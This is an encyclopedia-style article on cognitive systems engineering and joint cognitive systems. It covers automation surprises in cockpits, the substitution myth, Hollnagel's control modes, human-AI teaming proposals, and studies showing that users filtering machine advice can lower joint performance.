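# Joint cognitive systems and automation as a team player

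## Background: people supervising machines that decide

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines at work as one system. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the field in the early 1980s. They called its unit of study, people and machines pursuing a goal together, the joint cognitive system. A designer who accepts this idea judges a new machine by how well people perform with it, so a machine that performs well by itself can still fail this test. Most of the field's research is on work where mistakes are expensive or deadly, such as in nuclear plants, airliners and hospitals. From the 1990s, Woods and others also asked how to make automation a "team player", meaning a machine that people can coordinate with.

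The field grew out of industrial control, particularly nuclear power. Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a 2011 handbook entry, lists three problems of the 1970s that prompted it. Computers were making workplaces more complex. Organisations were introducing the new technology badly, and failures followed, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Designers also had only limited models of people at work, most of them linear, and some of these treated a person as a fairly simple information processor.

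### From operating to supervising

An operator who controls a chemical process by hand opens and closes valves and soon sees what each change did. When a computer takes over the valves, the operator stays in the control room with a different job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) named the two tasks that remain: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong. Nobody had really designed this job, since engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator.

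Taking over from automation is hard, partly because skills fade. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cited studies of operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. The expert also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators on manual plants would sometimes come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare, and the plant probably needs unusual actions.

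Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. The traditional remedy, keeping a written log, does not help much, because people can copy out readings without taking them in.

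Machines that make decisions add a further difficulty. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, yet the company installed the computer because it thought human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the operator's monitoring task was impossible. She based her argument on other people's experiments and on experience in plants, and she explained how the supervisor's job can go wrong but did not establish how often it does.

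Airline pilots went through a similar change. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, noted that automation could by then fly most of an airliner's route and, on some aircraft, land it. Pilots still set the flight plan, taxied, handled the take-off, talked to air traffic control and decided whether an automatic landing was appropriate. They also dealt with problems in flight. In a 2013 study that Johnson and Vera cite, commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. The figure is self-reported, and most of those situations might have ended harmlessly anyway. But there are so many flights a day that flying would be far more dangerous if even a tiny fraction of those situations led to accidents.

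In control rooms and cockpits, machines had mostly taken over control. Woods wrote in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) that this had shifted people's work from manual skill to monitoring, planning and managing faults. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis, also took over part of the thinking. Woods described their users as working beside a second, artificial, cognitive system. He worried about designs in which the program prompted the user for data, the user supplied it, and the program offered a solution for the user to accept or override. A doctor using such a program gathered data for it and filtered out its mistakes, but remained responsible for the patient.

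Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A supervisor plans, instructs the machine, watches it, diagnoses faults, steps in when necessary and learns from what happened. Supervisors do much of their watching through displays, meaning anything that presents the state of a machine or process to a person, from a dial or a warning light to a map on a cockpit screen.

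*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, uses the word "automation" for a device or system independently doing what a human formerly did. A broader sense covers a machine doing any work that a person did or could do, including deciding and planning. The broader sense suits this subject better because a new machine often does things that no particular employee ever did, such as recalculating a route every few seconds.

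### Automation surprise

An automation surprise happens when a machine does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explained how these surprises arise on the flight deck, drawing on their own studies of pilots, on surveys and on incident reports.

Pilots' misunderstandings of the autoflight system usually start with something small. The system has modes, settings that determine how it behaves and how it interprets what the pilot enters. A pilot may make an entry that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, or the system may change mode by itself because of an earlier entry, its internal logic or conditions that it senses. The crew is then wrong about what the automation is set to do, but nothing dramatic happens at first. Crews generally discovered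 the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays that showed the automation's state. For example, the aircraft might fly past the point where it should have begun to descend, or go through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there might be little time to recover, and in a few accidents there was too little.

Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when three conditions came together:

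- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person;
- its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations;
- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Pilots asked similar questions, such as "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?", as they might about an awkward colleague. Woods and Sarter quote a joke definition of an agent as a program so obscure that its user "must think of it as a quirky, but powerful, person". In cognitive systems engineering, an agent is any person or machine that acts in the work.

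In simulators, Woods and Sarter could directly observe the surprises that occurred when coordination between crews and automation broke down. In ordinary flying, these surprises happened occasionally, and most had no significant consequences. Only a few led to near misses or accidents. Crews and airlines had learned to protect themselves, for example by avoiding certain features. One training manager told the researchers that "when to click it off" was the most important thing to learn.

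Some developers replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had been erratic, while critics blamed too much automation. Woods and Sarter rejected both diagnoses and described a breakdown in coordination. Mode errors are their best case for this, because they require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently from one mode to the next. This leaves open which of the two is cheaper to fix, a question that airlines under pressure to shorten training had reason to care about. The problem persisted with newer aircraft, and in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still called surprises a significant safety concern. He described a continuing split between researchers who measure an individual's thinking against a norm and those who study how people and machines together make sense of a situation.

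### The substitution view

Much automation rests on the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. This is the substitution view, which its critics call the substitution myth. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) connected it with the old lists of what people do best and what machines do best. In a passage that Johnson and Vera quote, Dekker and Woods described it as the hope of "preserving the basic system while improving it on some output measure", such as cost or errors. The view is appealing because, as *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) observed, an outsider who watches people with a successful machine sees them doing what looks like the same task, only better or faster.

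Cognitive systems engineers rejected the view because giving a task to a machine creates new tasks for people. Someone has to set the machine's goals, check that it is working and step in when it is not, which takes skills the old job may not have required. People also change their routines to fit the machine, so the rest of the work changes too.

When a five-year-old starts helping with the dishes, the child washes and the adult, who used to wash, supervises. The adult moves the knives out of reach, tests the water, hands over the plastic cups first, and quietly rewashes a few plates afterwards. This is a different job that requires a different kind of attention, and the adult still cannot leave the kitchen. Someone who only counted the plates the child washed would miss this and conclude that the work had moved from the adult to the child. The arrangement may be well worth it, and in a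 few years the child will need no supervision.

Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about a household robot. It may do many things by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor its progress and control it. Engineers can plan for this extra work with the template in *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”*, which requires any model that moves work from a person to a machine to include the supervision of that machine. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, wanted buyers to understand this too, and listed lower staffing needs and less training among the benefits that armed forces wrongly expect.

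Automation can still be worthwhile, because the new work it creates may be much smaller or much safer than the old. Woods accepted that an automated decision system was a reasonable response to a dangerous environment, and Bradshaw and colleagues allowed that some manufacturing jobs need very little human involvement. The benefits and drawbacks have to be weighed case by case, and sometimes the drawbacks are greater. According to Johnson and Vera, the US Department of Defense found that its investments in autonomy had raised operating costs instead of lowering them.

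### The researchers and their institutions

Several of the field's ideas trace back to the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues studied how to support the operators of nuclear plants. Sanderson (2017) tells part of this history in *Understanding Cognitive Work*. After Three Mile Island, Hollnagel, Rasmussen and O. M. Pedersen needed a way to compare very different records of operators at work, including event reports, interviews and recordings from training simulators. Their 1981 report set out a method for working step by step from such records to general descriptions of what competent operators do. They meant it as a practical tool for engineers. Hollnagel and Woods were publishing together by 1982, and the method shaped their later field studies.

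Woods was then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh. He later moved to the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory at Ohio State University and studied cockpit automation with Nadine Sarter. Rasmussen's group developed a related but separate approach, which includes work domain analysis, a way of describing what people and machines control.

A second group of researchers formed in the 2000s to study teamwork between people and machines. Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how experienced people such as fire commanders make decisions, wrote with Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich about what people and machines need to work together. Bradshaw and Feltovich worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) trace the group's theory to the linguist Herbert Clark, who had studied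 activities in which each party's actions depend on the other's.

### Two questions about design

The work of these researchers leads to two questions. The first is what people should be able to see and change in the machine. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) answered that users need to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to redirect them easily when they see a need to intervene. The second question is what people should be able to see in the process that the machine controls, such as the heat in a boiler or the path of an aircraft. A supervisor who knows exactly what the autopilot is set to do also needs to know whether the aircraft is too high.

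## The joint cognitive system as the unit of analysis

Answering either question requires first deciding which people and machines to study together. Hollnagel and Woods call this unit the joint cognitive system, and their definition of it changed considerably between 1983 and 2005.

### Three definitions

In *Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles* (1983), Hollnagel and Woods described a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. Such a system pursues goals, can view a problem in more than one way, and draws on both existing knowledge and incoming data. They also wrote that its behaviour rests on manipulating symbols, the usual account of intelligence in AI research at the time. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (Flach, 2017) quotes a passage in which they called a person "obviously" a cognitive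 system, a machine potentially one, and a person and machine together "definitely" one.

Operators have a model of the machine they work with, and Hollnagel and Woods pointed out that the machine also contains an image of its operator. A control panel that lists forty alarms in order of arrival, for instance, reflects an assumption that someone can sort through them. The designer has to make such assumptions fit how users think, as well as what they can reach and see.

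Woods kept most of this description in 1985 but dropped the symbols. He counted people, artificial cognitive systems, and combinations of the two as three kinds of cognitive system. He said an effective combination should perform better than the person or the machine could alone. Joint performance depends on how the parts are arranged, so a good program and a competent user can still make a poor system.

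The definition changed again in Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. According to *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of the book and its sequel, the book defines a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour with experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, so these ends are kinds of order, such as a steady reactor temperature or an aircraft on its intended path. In a summary of the field, Hollnagel says more plainly that a cognitive system can control what it does.

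The definition no longer included knowledge or symbols, so an observer could check from outside whether a system qualified as cognitive. Organisations now qualified too. A joint cognitive system became any two or more systems considered together, provided that at least one of them is cognitive. Baxter explains that a person alone is therefore not a joint system, but a person using a tool is, and so are two people. The other parts can also be rules, which Sanderson calls social artefacts.

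Hollnagel and Woods also replaced "interaction" with "co-agency" as the defining feature of a joint system. This shifts the analysis from what passes between a person and a machine to what the two together do to something else, such as the aircraft's path. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes this as the difference between interacting with an interface and interacting through it.

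The book distinguishes two ways a machine can mediate between a person and the work. In an "embodiment" relation, the machine amplifies the person's abilities, as binoculars do. In a "hermeneutic" relation, it interprets the process for the operator, who then experiences the machine's interpretation of the world and may understand the underlying process only superficially. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for embodiment. They expected this to become harder as computers grew more sophisticated, because people would be more likely to rely on them to interpret the process.

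### Where the system ends

Cognitive systems engineers draw the boundary of a joint system around whatever carries out a function, such as landing an aircraft. *Work with technology*, the opening chapter of a 1995 book on expertise, calls the choice of how much to include "entirely pragmatic". Sometimes the boundary is the walls of a control room, but often the analyst also has to include management, training or software design, even though the people responsible for these work elsewhere and may have finished years earlier.

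A simulated flight illustrates why the choice of boundary matters. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues analysed twelve airline crews flying an approach at the end of a long flight in a Boeing 747 simulator. Wind and poor visibility forced every crew to abandon the landing and climb away. During the climb, the autopilot stopped following the heading it had been given. Birds then hit the aircraft, causing one engine to fail and two more to surge and stall until the crew reduced their thrust. The researchers drew their boundary around the two pilots and the aircraft's systems, but the same events can be examined with a narrower or wider boundary.

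If the unit of analysis is the **pilot and autopilot**, the problem is a faulty heading control. The pilot has to notice that the aircraft is not turning, disconnect the autopilot and steer by hand. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off, and the others discovered the fault fairly quickly. An analyst who looked only at this unit would conclude that the failure had hardly mattered.

On the flight deck, two pilots now have three damaged engines and a second approach to prepare, so it matters who is flying by hand and what that person can no longer attend to. One crew that had switched the autopilot off before the fault later turned it back on to reduce workload, then checked that it was working. Two crews that had experienced the fault never reconsidered using the autopilot, although one of them still made enough time to deal with the engines carefully. Another crew discussed the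 engines until too little time remained, without establishing their condition or deciding what to do. An analyst watching only one pilot and the autopilot would miss this failure of coordination between the two pilots.

**The flight deck with air traffic control.** The experts who rated the crews expected them to ask controllers about the weather and which runways were available, and to avoid landing with a tailwind. One crew took a short turn back towards the airport and ran out of time for its tasks. This looks like poor time management if only the cockpit is analysed, but the crew and controllers can negotiate the length of the route back. The heading fault is also a problem for other aircraft, because a controller who assigns a heading arranges the surrounding traffic on the assumption that the aircraft is following it.

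Changing how people work can move the boundary of the joint cognitive system. Hollnagel (2007), in *Flight decks and free flight*, considered a proposal to let crews choose their own routes with less direction from the ground. Researchers had mostly asked how this would affect pilots. Hollnagel argued that it would also change the structure of the work, and that researchers needed to understand who would control what before they could predict pilots' performance.

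### Control and its four modes

If a cognitive system is one that controls what it does, an analyst needs a way to describe how well it does so. Hollnagel's contextual control model, published in 1993, represents control as a cycle. The crew's understanding of the situation leads to an action, the action and any disturbances change the process, and feedback from the process changes the crew's understanding. The model separates what people can do from how they choose among those actions in a particular context. Hollnagel divided the quality of that choice into four modes.

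| Mode | Goals in view | Time that seems available | How people judge results | How people choose actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Too little | Barely | At random |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just enough | By the obvious outcome | From habit or association |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Enough | In detail | From plans and experience |
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Thoroughly | From predictions |

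A crew in the scrambled mode tries whatever action is at hand. In the opportunistic mode it responds to the most noticeable alarm, in the tactical mode it follows a known procedure, and in the strategic mode it also considers what the next hour will require. An expert team can pass through all four modes in one shift.

The time people think they have is one of the main influences on their control mode. If someone already acting at random makes a wrong move, they end up further from the goal with less time left, and may panic. A correct move brings the goal closer, so the remaining time seems more adequate and control improves. Training, the interface and support from the organisation all affect how much time people think they have.

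In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001), Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues tested the model on 24 teams of four. Each team balanced supply and demand in a simulated gas network for about an hour, with each member running one of four areas. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a control mode. A second researcher coded three of the recordings, and the two sets of codes agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

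Hollnagel had predicted that people would generally move between neighbouring modes, and 275 of the 280 changes that the researchers counted fit this prediction. This is weaker support than it looks, because people who rate anything on an ordered scale every minute will usually record small steps. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Teams sitting together spent more time in the tactical mode, while teams whose members sat apart and used a three-dimensional picture of the network spent more time in the scrambled mode. Three quarters of the participants were students, and everyone had only an hour's training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experienced gas controllers behave.

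In the 747 simulator, Woltjer and colleagues found that crews in the tactical and strategic modes tended to do what industry experts wanted. A crew that alternated between evaluating and acting, and then reviewed its actions, completed 71% of the experts' items for handling the engines, while a crew that talked without deciding completed 29%. But two crews scored 57%, one in the tactical mode and one in the opportunistic mode. The researchers judged the modes subjectively, and for this comparison they chose nine crews from near the top and bottom of the experts' scores, which tends to make a relationship look stronger.

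They also used Hollnagel's extended version of the model, in which several cycles run at once. The lower layers are moving the controls and setting a speed or heading. The higher layers are monitoring the plan and deciding what the flight should now aim for. Better crews moved often between the layers, so a strange engine reading led them to reconsider the runway. Weaker crews made decisions that nobody carried out, or noticed things that never affected the plan.

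### People, artefacts and the world

In the control cycle, the process being controlled also affects the controller. Cognitive systems engineers make this explicit in the cognitive systems triad, which consists of agents, the artefacts they use, and the demands of the world they work in. Woods published an early version in 1988. According to Sanderson, Woods kept the three together because each shapes the others, so an analyst cannot study them separately and add up the results.

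Yan Xiao's study of how anaesthetists prepare for operations, which Sanderson describes in a different context, also illustrates the point. Every patient is different, and the monitors give only a partial view of the patient's condition. The anaesthetists filled syringes in advance and laid them out systematically. The layout reminded them what to do and reduced their work during busy moments. A psychologist who tested their memory in a quiet office would learn nothing about this, because there would be no syringes to arrange and no patient who might suddenly deteriorate. An engineer who examined only the equipment would see the syringes but not how the anaesthetists used the layout.

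The triad therefore implies that research participants should be qualified, the problems should be ones that occur in their work, and the tools should resemble those they normally use. By these standards, the 747 experiment is much better evidence than the gas network study, though it is also much more expensive.

### Neighbouring ideas

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, developed a similar idea called distributed cognition. *What Is a Cognitive System?* (Lintern, 2007) describes Hutchins's best-known case, the navigation of a US Navy ship through enclosed waters. A crew member in the pilothouse announces when to take a sighting. Others on the wings of the bridge measure the bearings of landmarks, and a plotter turns the bearings into a position on a chart. The team and its instruments compute the ship's course, although perhaps nobody on board could explain the whole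 computation.

In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins applied the same approach to aircraft, treating the entire flight deck as a cognitive system whose design affects how information moves through it. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, gives an everyday example. A weather radar displays a storm, the first officer begins looking for another route, and the captain sees this and realises, before either pilot has spoken, that the flight must divert.

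The two approaches overlap so much that many researchers use both, but they differ in emphasis. Hutchins traced how information is represented and passed along, whereas Hollnagel and Woods wanted to know whether the system stays in control and how a designer could help. They also treat machines differently. Hutchins described instruments as tools that people direct, whereas Hollnagel and Woods were ready to call technology a team player, which Lintern objected to. Whether technology can be a team player is a question for the theory of joint activity.

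The contrast is sharper with information-processing models, which dominated human factors research when the field began and represent an operator as someone who receives information, processes it and responds. Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods instead saw people as actively looking for information and selecting it. This choice affects design because an operator who only responds needs good alarms, while one who looks for information needs to be able to explore the plant when nothing is wrong. Stanton and colleagues cite research on control rooms in which engineers constantly extracted information to stay aware of the process.

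The field's name has caused confusion. Flach reports Hollnagel's explanation that "cognitive systems engineering" can mean either the engineering of cognitive systems or systems engineering done from a cognitive point of view. Hollnagel and Woods intended the first meaning. In the second sense, an engineer divides a system into components, notices that some are human, and asks a psychologist about those. Flach objects that this approach misses abilities that arise only when the components work together, and compares the system to a sports team, which is more than a collection of people.

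### Objections

The choice of boundary can influence the conclusion. An airline investigating the 747 flight might prefer a boundary around the pilots, while the pilots' union might prefer one that includes the airline's training department. Baxter argues that the boundary follows from the system's purpose and the question under study, and that analysts must state it explicitly. This is reasonable for a single analysis, since others can then redraw the boundary and check whether the conclusion still holds. It is less helpful when an engineer compares two designs, because if one design moves work from the cockpit to the control tower, a boundary around the cockpit will make that design appear to reduce the total work.

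The definition also admits a great deal. Hollnagel himself writes that practically all activities in industrial societies involve joint cognitive systems. Sanderson quotes another passage of the 2005 book that requires only "anti-entropic behavior", without any mention of experience, and on that wording even a thermostat seems to qualify. In practice, researchers narrow the field by choosing systems with at least one of three features that Baxter lists:

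- getting a response takes more than a simple action;
- the artefact is partly unpredictable to its users;
- events develop at a pace that the users do not set.

These features explain why the field studies airliners rather than pencils, but they guide the choice of cases and do not fix the definition. Calling something a "joint cognitive system" is best understood as a decision about what to study, and we learn very little about a thing by showing that it qualifies as one.

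A more practical worry is that nobody will be to blame if the whole system acts. IFATCA answers that only people can be responsible, since people decide how much authority to give technology, and it includes designers, supervisors, managers and politicians as well as operators. *Work with technology* instead assigns responsibility for the system's performance to the operator in charge. Controllers have an obvious interest in IFATCA's wider view, although this does not make it wrong. The joint view is useful mainly for explaining an accident, which is a separate task from deciding who must answer for it. An employer or court that used it to assign responsibility would still need to establish what each person knew and could have changed.

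Hollnagel and Woods seem to call machines cognitive without arguing for it. Lintern says that devices do not reason and that people reason with their help. Their 1983 definition is open to this objection because it attributes knowledge to cognitive systems, and Hollnagel and Woods said that machines might already be such systems. The later definition concerns only behaviour. Hollnagel says that it is practical to describe these systems "as if" they had a purpose, and that the purpose of a joint system is often that of its human members. A joint system also needs only one cognitive member. Someone who believes that no machine has ever thought can therefore still study a pilot and an autopilot together.

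### The AI as a second cognitive agent

Some researchers have recently given up that neutrality. Wei Xu, Zaifeng Gao and their colleagues have proposed a "human-AI joint cognitive system", in which the person and the AI are cooperating cognitive agents. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as partners of equal cognitive standing. Each perceives the situation, understands it and predicts what will happen, and they exchange the results through a shared interface. They also trust each other to varying degrees and share decisions and control, but the person leads and has the final say.

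In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) insists on human leadership of human-AI teams. Older machines followed fixed rules and waited for instructions, while AI systems can learn, start actions themselves and monitor the user's condition. Xu considers AI systems potential collaborators, although he thinks current ones are not effective collaborators. Other researchers had warned that talk of human-AI teams could lead developers to build systems that people no longer control. Xu accepts this concern and makes human authority a design requirement.

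The new framework changes the original idea by requiring two cognitive members, where Hollnagel and Woods required only one. It also has two agents exchanging information through an interface, which returns attention to the interaction that co-agency was meant to replace. Its sequence of perceiving, understanding and predicting comes from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes what an individual knows about a changing situation. Woltjer and colleagues list situation awareness among the information-processing concepts that Hollnagel was offering an alternative to.

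The 2005 definition describes how a system behaves but does not specify who should be in charge of it. Xu and his colleagues add that a human should be. This makes their proposal more useful to someone writing requirements, but it does not make that authority easy to exercise, for the reason Bainbridge gave about checking a computer's decisions.

Gao and colleagues have applied the framework to partly automated cars. In one design, the car displays what it has detected, how it interprets this and what it predicts will happen next. They report that better understanding between driver and car helped drivers adjust their trust as conditions such as traffic density changed. They acknowledge that researchers still lack long-term data on effects such as loss of skill, and do not know the best way to transfer control between a person and an AI. The driving result is a good reason to show people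 the car's predictions, but a designer could do that without regarding the car as a cognitive partner.

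## Why good machine advice can lower joint performance

A person who has the final say over a machine's answers can make the results worse. Woods argued this in 1985, using the example of an imaginary expert system, a "computer consultant" that is usually right. He expected that a person using it might do no better than the program alone, and possibly worse.

### The computer consultant

The argument starts from the developers' goal, which is a program that gives the right answer more often than the people who now do the job. They judge the program by that standard and treat how people will use it as secondary.

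The program cannot examine a patient, so the doctor gathers the data, in effect serving as the program's interface to the patient, while the program determines which data are needed next. Woods cited research showing that this kind of machine control can harm the performance of both the user and the whole system. Developers knew that doctors often declined to follow such programs but saw this as a problem with the doctors. One proposal that Woods quoted would have let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them.

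The doctor also has to filter out the program's bad answers, but can only accept or reject each one and is still responsible for the result. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double-bind. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the program would be too serious for the doctor, the doctor may accept every answer. Another doctor may reject every answer and find reasons to call the program unreliable. Neither doctor is separating good answers from bad. Woods noted that researchers had already observed this with simpler decision aids. By contrast, when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both authority and responsibility.

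Even a doctor with real authority would find filtering hard. It takes expertise to recognise a wrong answer, and that expertise may fade if the program does most of the diagnosing. The output could also mislead, because these programs often listed several diagnoses with a confidence value for each, and the display suggested that the size of the gaps between values mattered when only the ranking was usually meaningful. Explanations might have helped, but Woods had heard commercial developers worry that a series of them would reveal enough to help competitors. The doctor could also make an independent diagnosis and compare the two, but this duplicates the program's work, and a doctor who disagrees with the program still faces the double-bind.

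Woods gave the example of a real complaint from chip design. A program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer does not know why the program put the components where it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem.

Woods's argument is a good reason to test the person and the program together, but it could not establish how often the pair would do badly. Developers choose whether to make the user a data gatherer. Woods wrote that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at filtering, and he left readers to judge how closely real expert systems resembled his imaginary one.

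### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A mathematical model from signal detection theory supported Woods's argument. The theory describes how well someone sorts cases into two kinds, such as faulty and normal, when the evidence is imperfect. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory measures accuracy and bias separately and applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

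Sensitivity measures accuracy, or how well the observer can tell faulty cases from sound ones. The response criterion measures bias, or how much evidence the observer needs before calling a case faulty. Two factory inspectors with equally good eyesight can have very different criteria. If one stops the line for any scratch and the other only for an obvious crack, the first will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

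In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied the theory to two decision makers in series. An automatic monitor watches a process and raises an alarm when the evidence passes its criterion. An operator then looks at the data, decides whether the alarm is genuine and chooses what to do. Each has a sensitivity and a criterion. The analysis showed that the two together could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on the monitor's criterion, the operator's workload and how the operator monitors.

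An invented example shows why the monitor's criterion matters. Suppose a monitor takes 10,000 readings, and the process is faulty in 100 of them. With a lenient criterion, the monitor catches 95 of the faults but also raises 990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. With a stricter criterion and the same sensitivity, it catches only 73 faults but raises 99 false alarms, so about four alarms in ten are real. An engineer testing the monitor alone might prefer the lenient setting because it misses fewer faults. But a busy operator may stop checking alarms that are usually false, and then the stricter setting would catch more faults in practice.

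Sorkin and Woods found that an alarm quickly loses its value as evidence when the monitor is biased for or against reporting a fault, even if the monitor is sensitive. They also concluded that the operator should treat the monitor's output as evidence to weigh alongside the other data. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, users tend to disregard an imperfect aid's advice even when it might help them.

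### A worked example

The same two measures describe a person filtering a machine's advice. Sensitivity is the person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs to reject advice. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

The machine is right with probability *m* = 0.9. The user accepts right advice with probability *a* and rejects wrong advice with probability *r*. After rejecting an answer, the user solves the problem alone and is right with probability *p* = 0.7. The pair's score is then

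*m*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*] + (1 − *m*)*rp*

The user improves on the machine by rejecting a wrong answer and then finding the right one. The user does harm by rejecting a right answer and then getting the problem wrong. So the pair beats the machine only if

(1 − *m*)*rp* > *m*(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Consider two users who differ mainly in how readily they reject advice.

| | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
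|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (*a*) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Rejects wrong advice (*r*) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | about 1.1 | about 1.0 |
| Right answers rejected per 1,000 cases | 45 | 135 |
| Wrong answers rejected per 1,000 cases | 30 | 50 |
| Score of the pair | 0.9075 | 0.8945 |

The sceptical user catches more of the machine's mistakes, yet the pair scores below the 0.9 that the machine scores alone. Of the 185 answers this user rejects, 135 (73%) are right. Working alone, the user gets only 70% right, so the rejections do more harm than good. The trusting user rejects 75 answers, of which only 60% are right, so replacing them raises the pair's score. Rejecting an answer improves the joint score on average only when that answer is less likely to be right than the user's own.

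Most of the drop in joint performance comes from the difference in the users' criterion, not the small difference in their sensitivity. Sensitivity here is *d′*, the distance between a user's rates of accepting right and wrong advice after both are converted to positions on the normal curve. If the sceptical user had exactly the trusting user's sensitivity and still rejected half of the wrong advice, the pair would score just under 0.9.

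A user who knew *m* and *p* would never have to do worse than the machine, because they could match it by accepting all its advice. Users seldom know either number. The double-bind also shifts their criterion for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as who will be blamed.

The example assumes that the advice does not change *p*, so someone who has just read a wrong answer is as good at solving the problem as someone who has not. It also assumes that the user is equally good at the problems the machine gets right and the ones it gets wrong, although the second kind may be harder for everyone.

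### Technicians and pilots

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system, much like the imaginary consultant, to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program chose the tests, and the technicians carried them out and reported the results. This went wrong when an instruction was ambiguous, a technician made a mistake, or the device was in a condition the designers had not foreseen. The program could not recover by itself, so the outcome depended on what the technician knew. Technicians who formed their own ideas about the fault and took an active part did better than those who only followed instructions. This fits Woods's argument, though the more active technicians may also have known more.

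An experiment with airline pilots tested different designs against each other. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 pilots from eight major airlines to replan flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each was randomly assigned to one of three versions of a planning program:

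- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the request version, pilots could also ask for the shortest route that met limits they had set, such as no more than light turbulence.
- The automatic version had both of these features, and it suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

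All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases. In one case, designed to favour the computer, the southern route around a storm looked easier but had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had never looked at the wind map. In the other two groups, 19 of the 20 pilots went north.

Another case showed the program's brittleness, the sharp fall in performance when a situation goes beyond what a system was built to handle. Thunderstorms were scattered along much of the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Because the program treated the weather forecast as certain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown together. One pilot in the sketching group chose this route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group.

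Layton and colleagues concluded that the design could lead 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. This overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose that plan without any suggestion. The groups were also so small that, if the sketching and automatic versions were equally safe, a difference at least as large as one pilot versus four would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

The records of what the pilots did are more persuasive. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group, so they were not blindly accepting the suggestion. Several of them drew a western route, rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's eastern route, which they examined much less critically. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

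In an earlier case, pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in where the route passed close to a storm. Many then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and kept further away. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine. Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" a shallow explanation because the suggestion had changed what the pilots looked at, and therefore what questions they asked.

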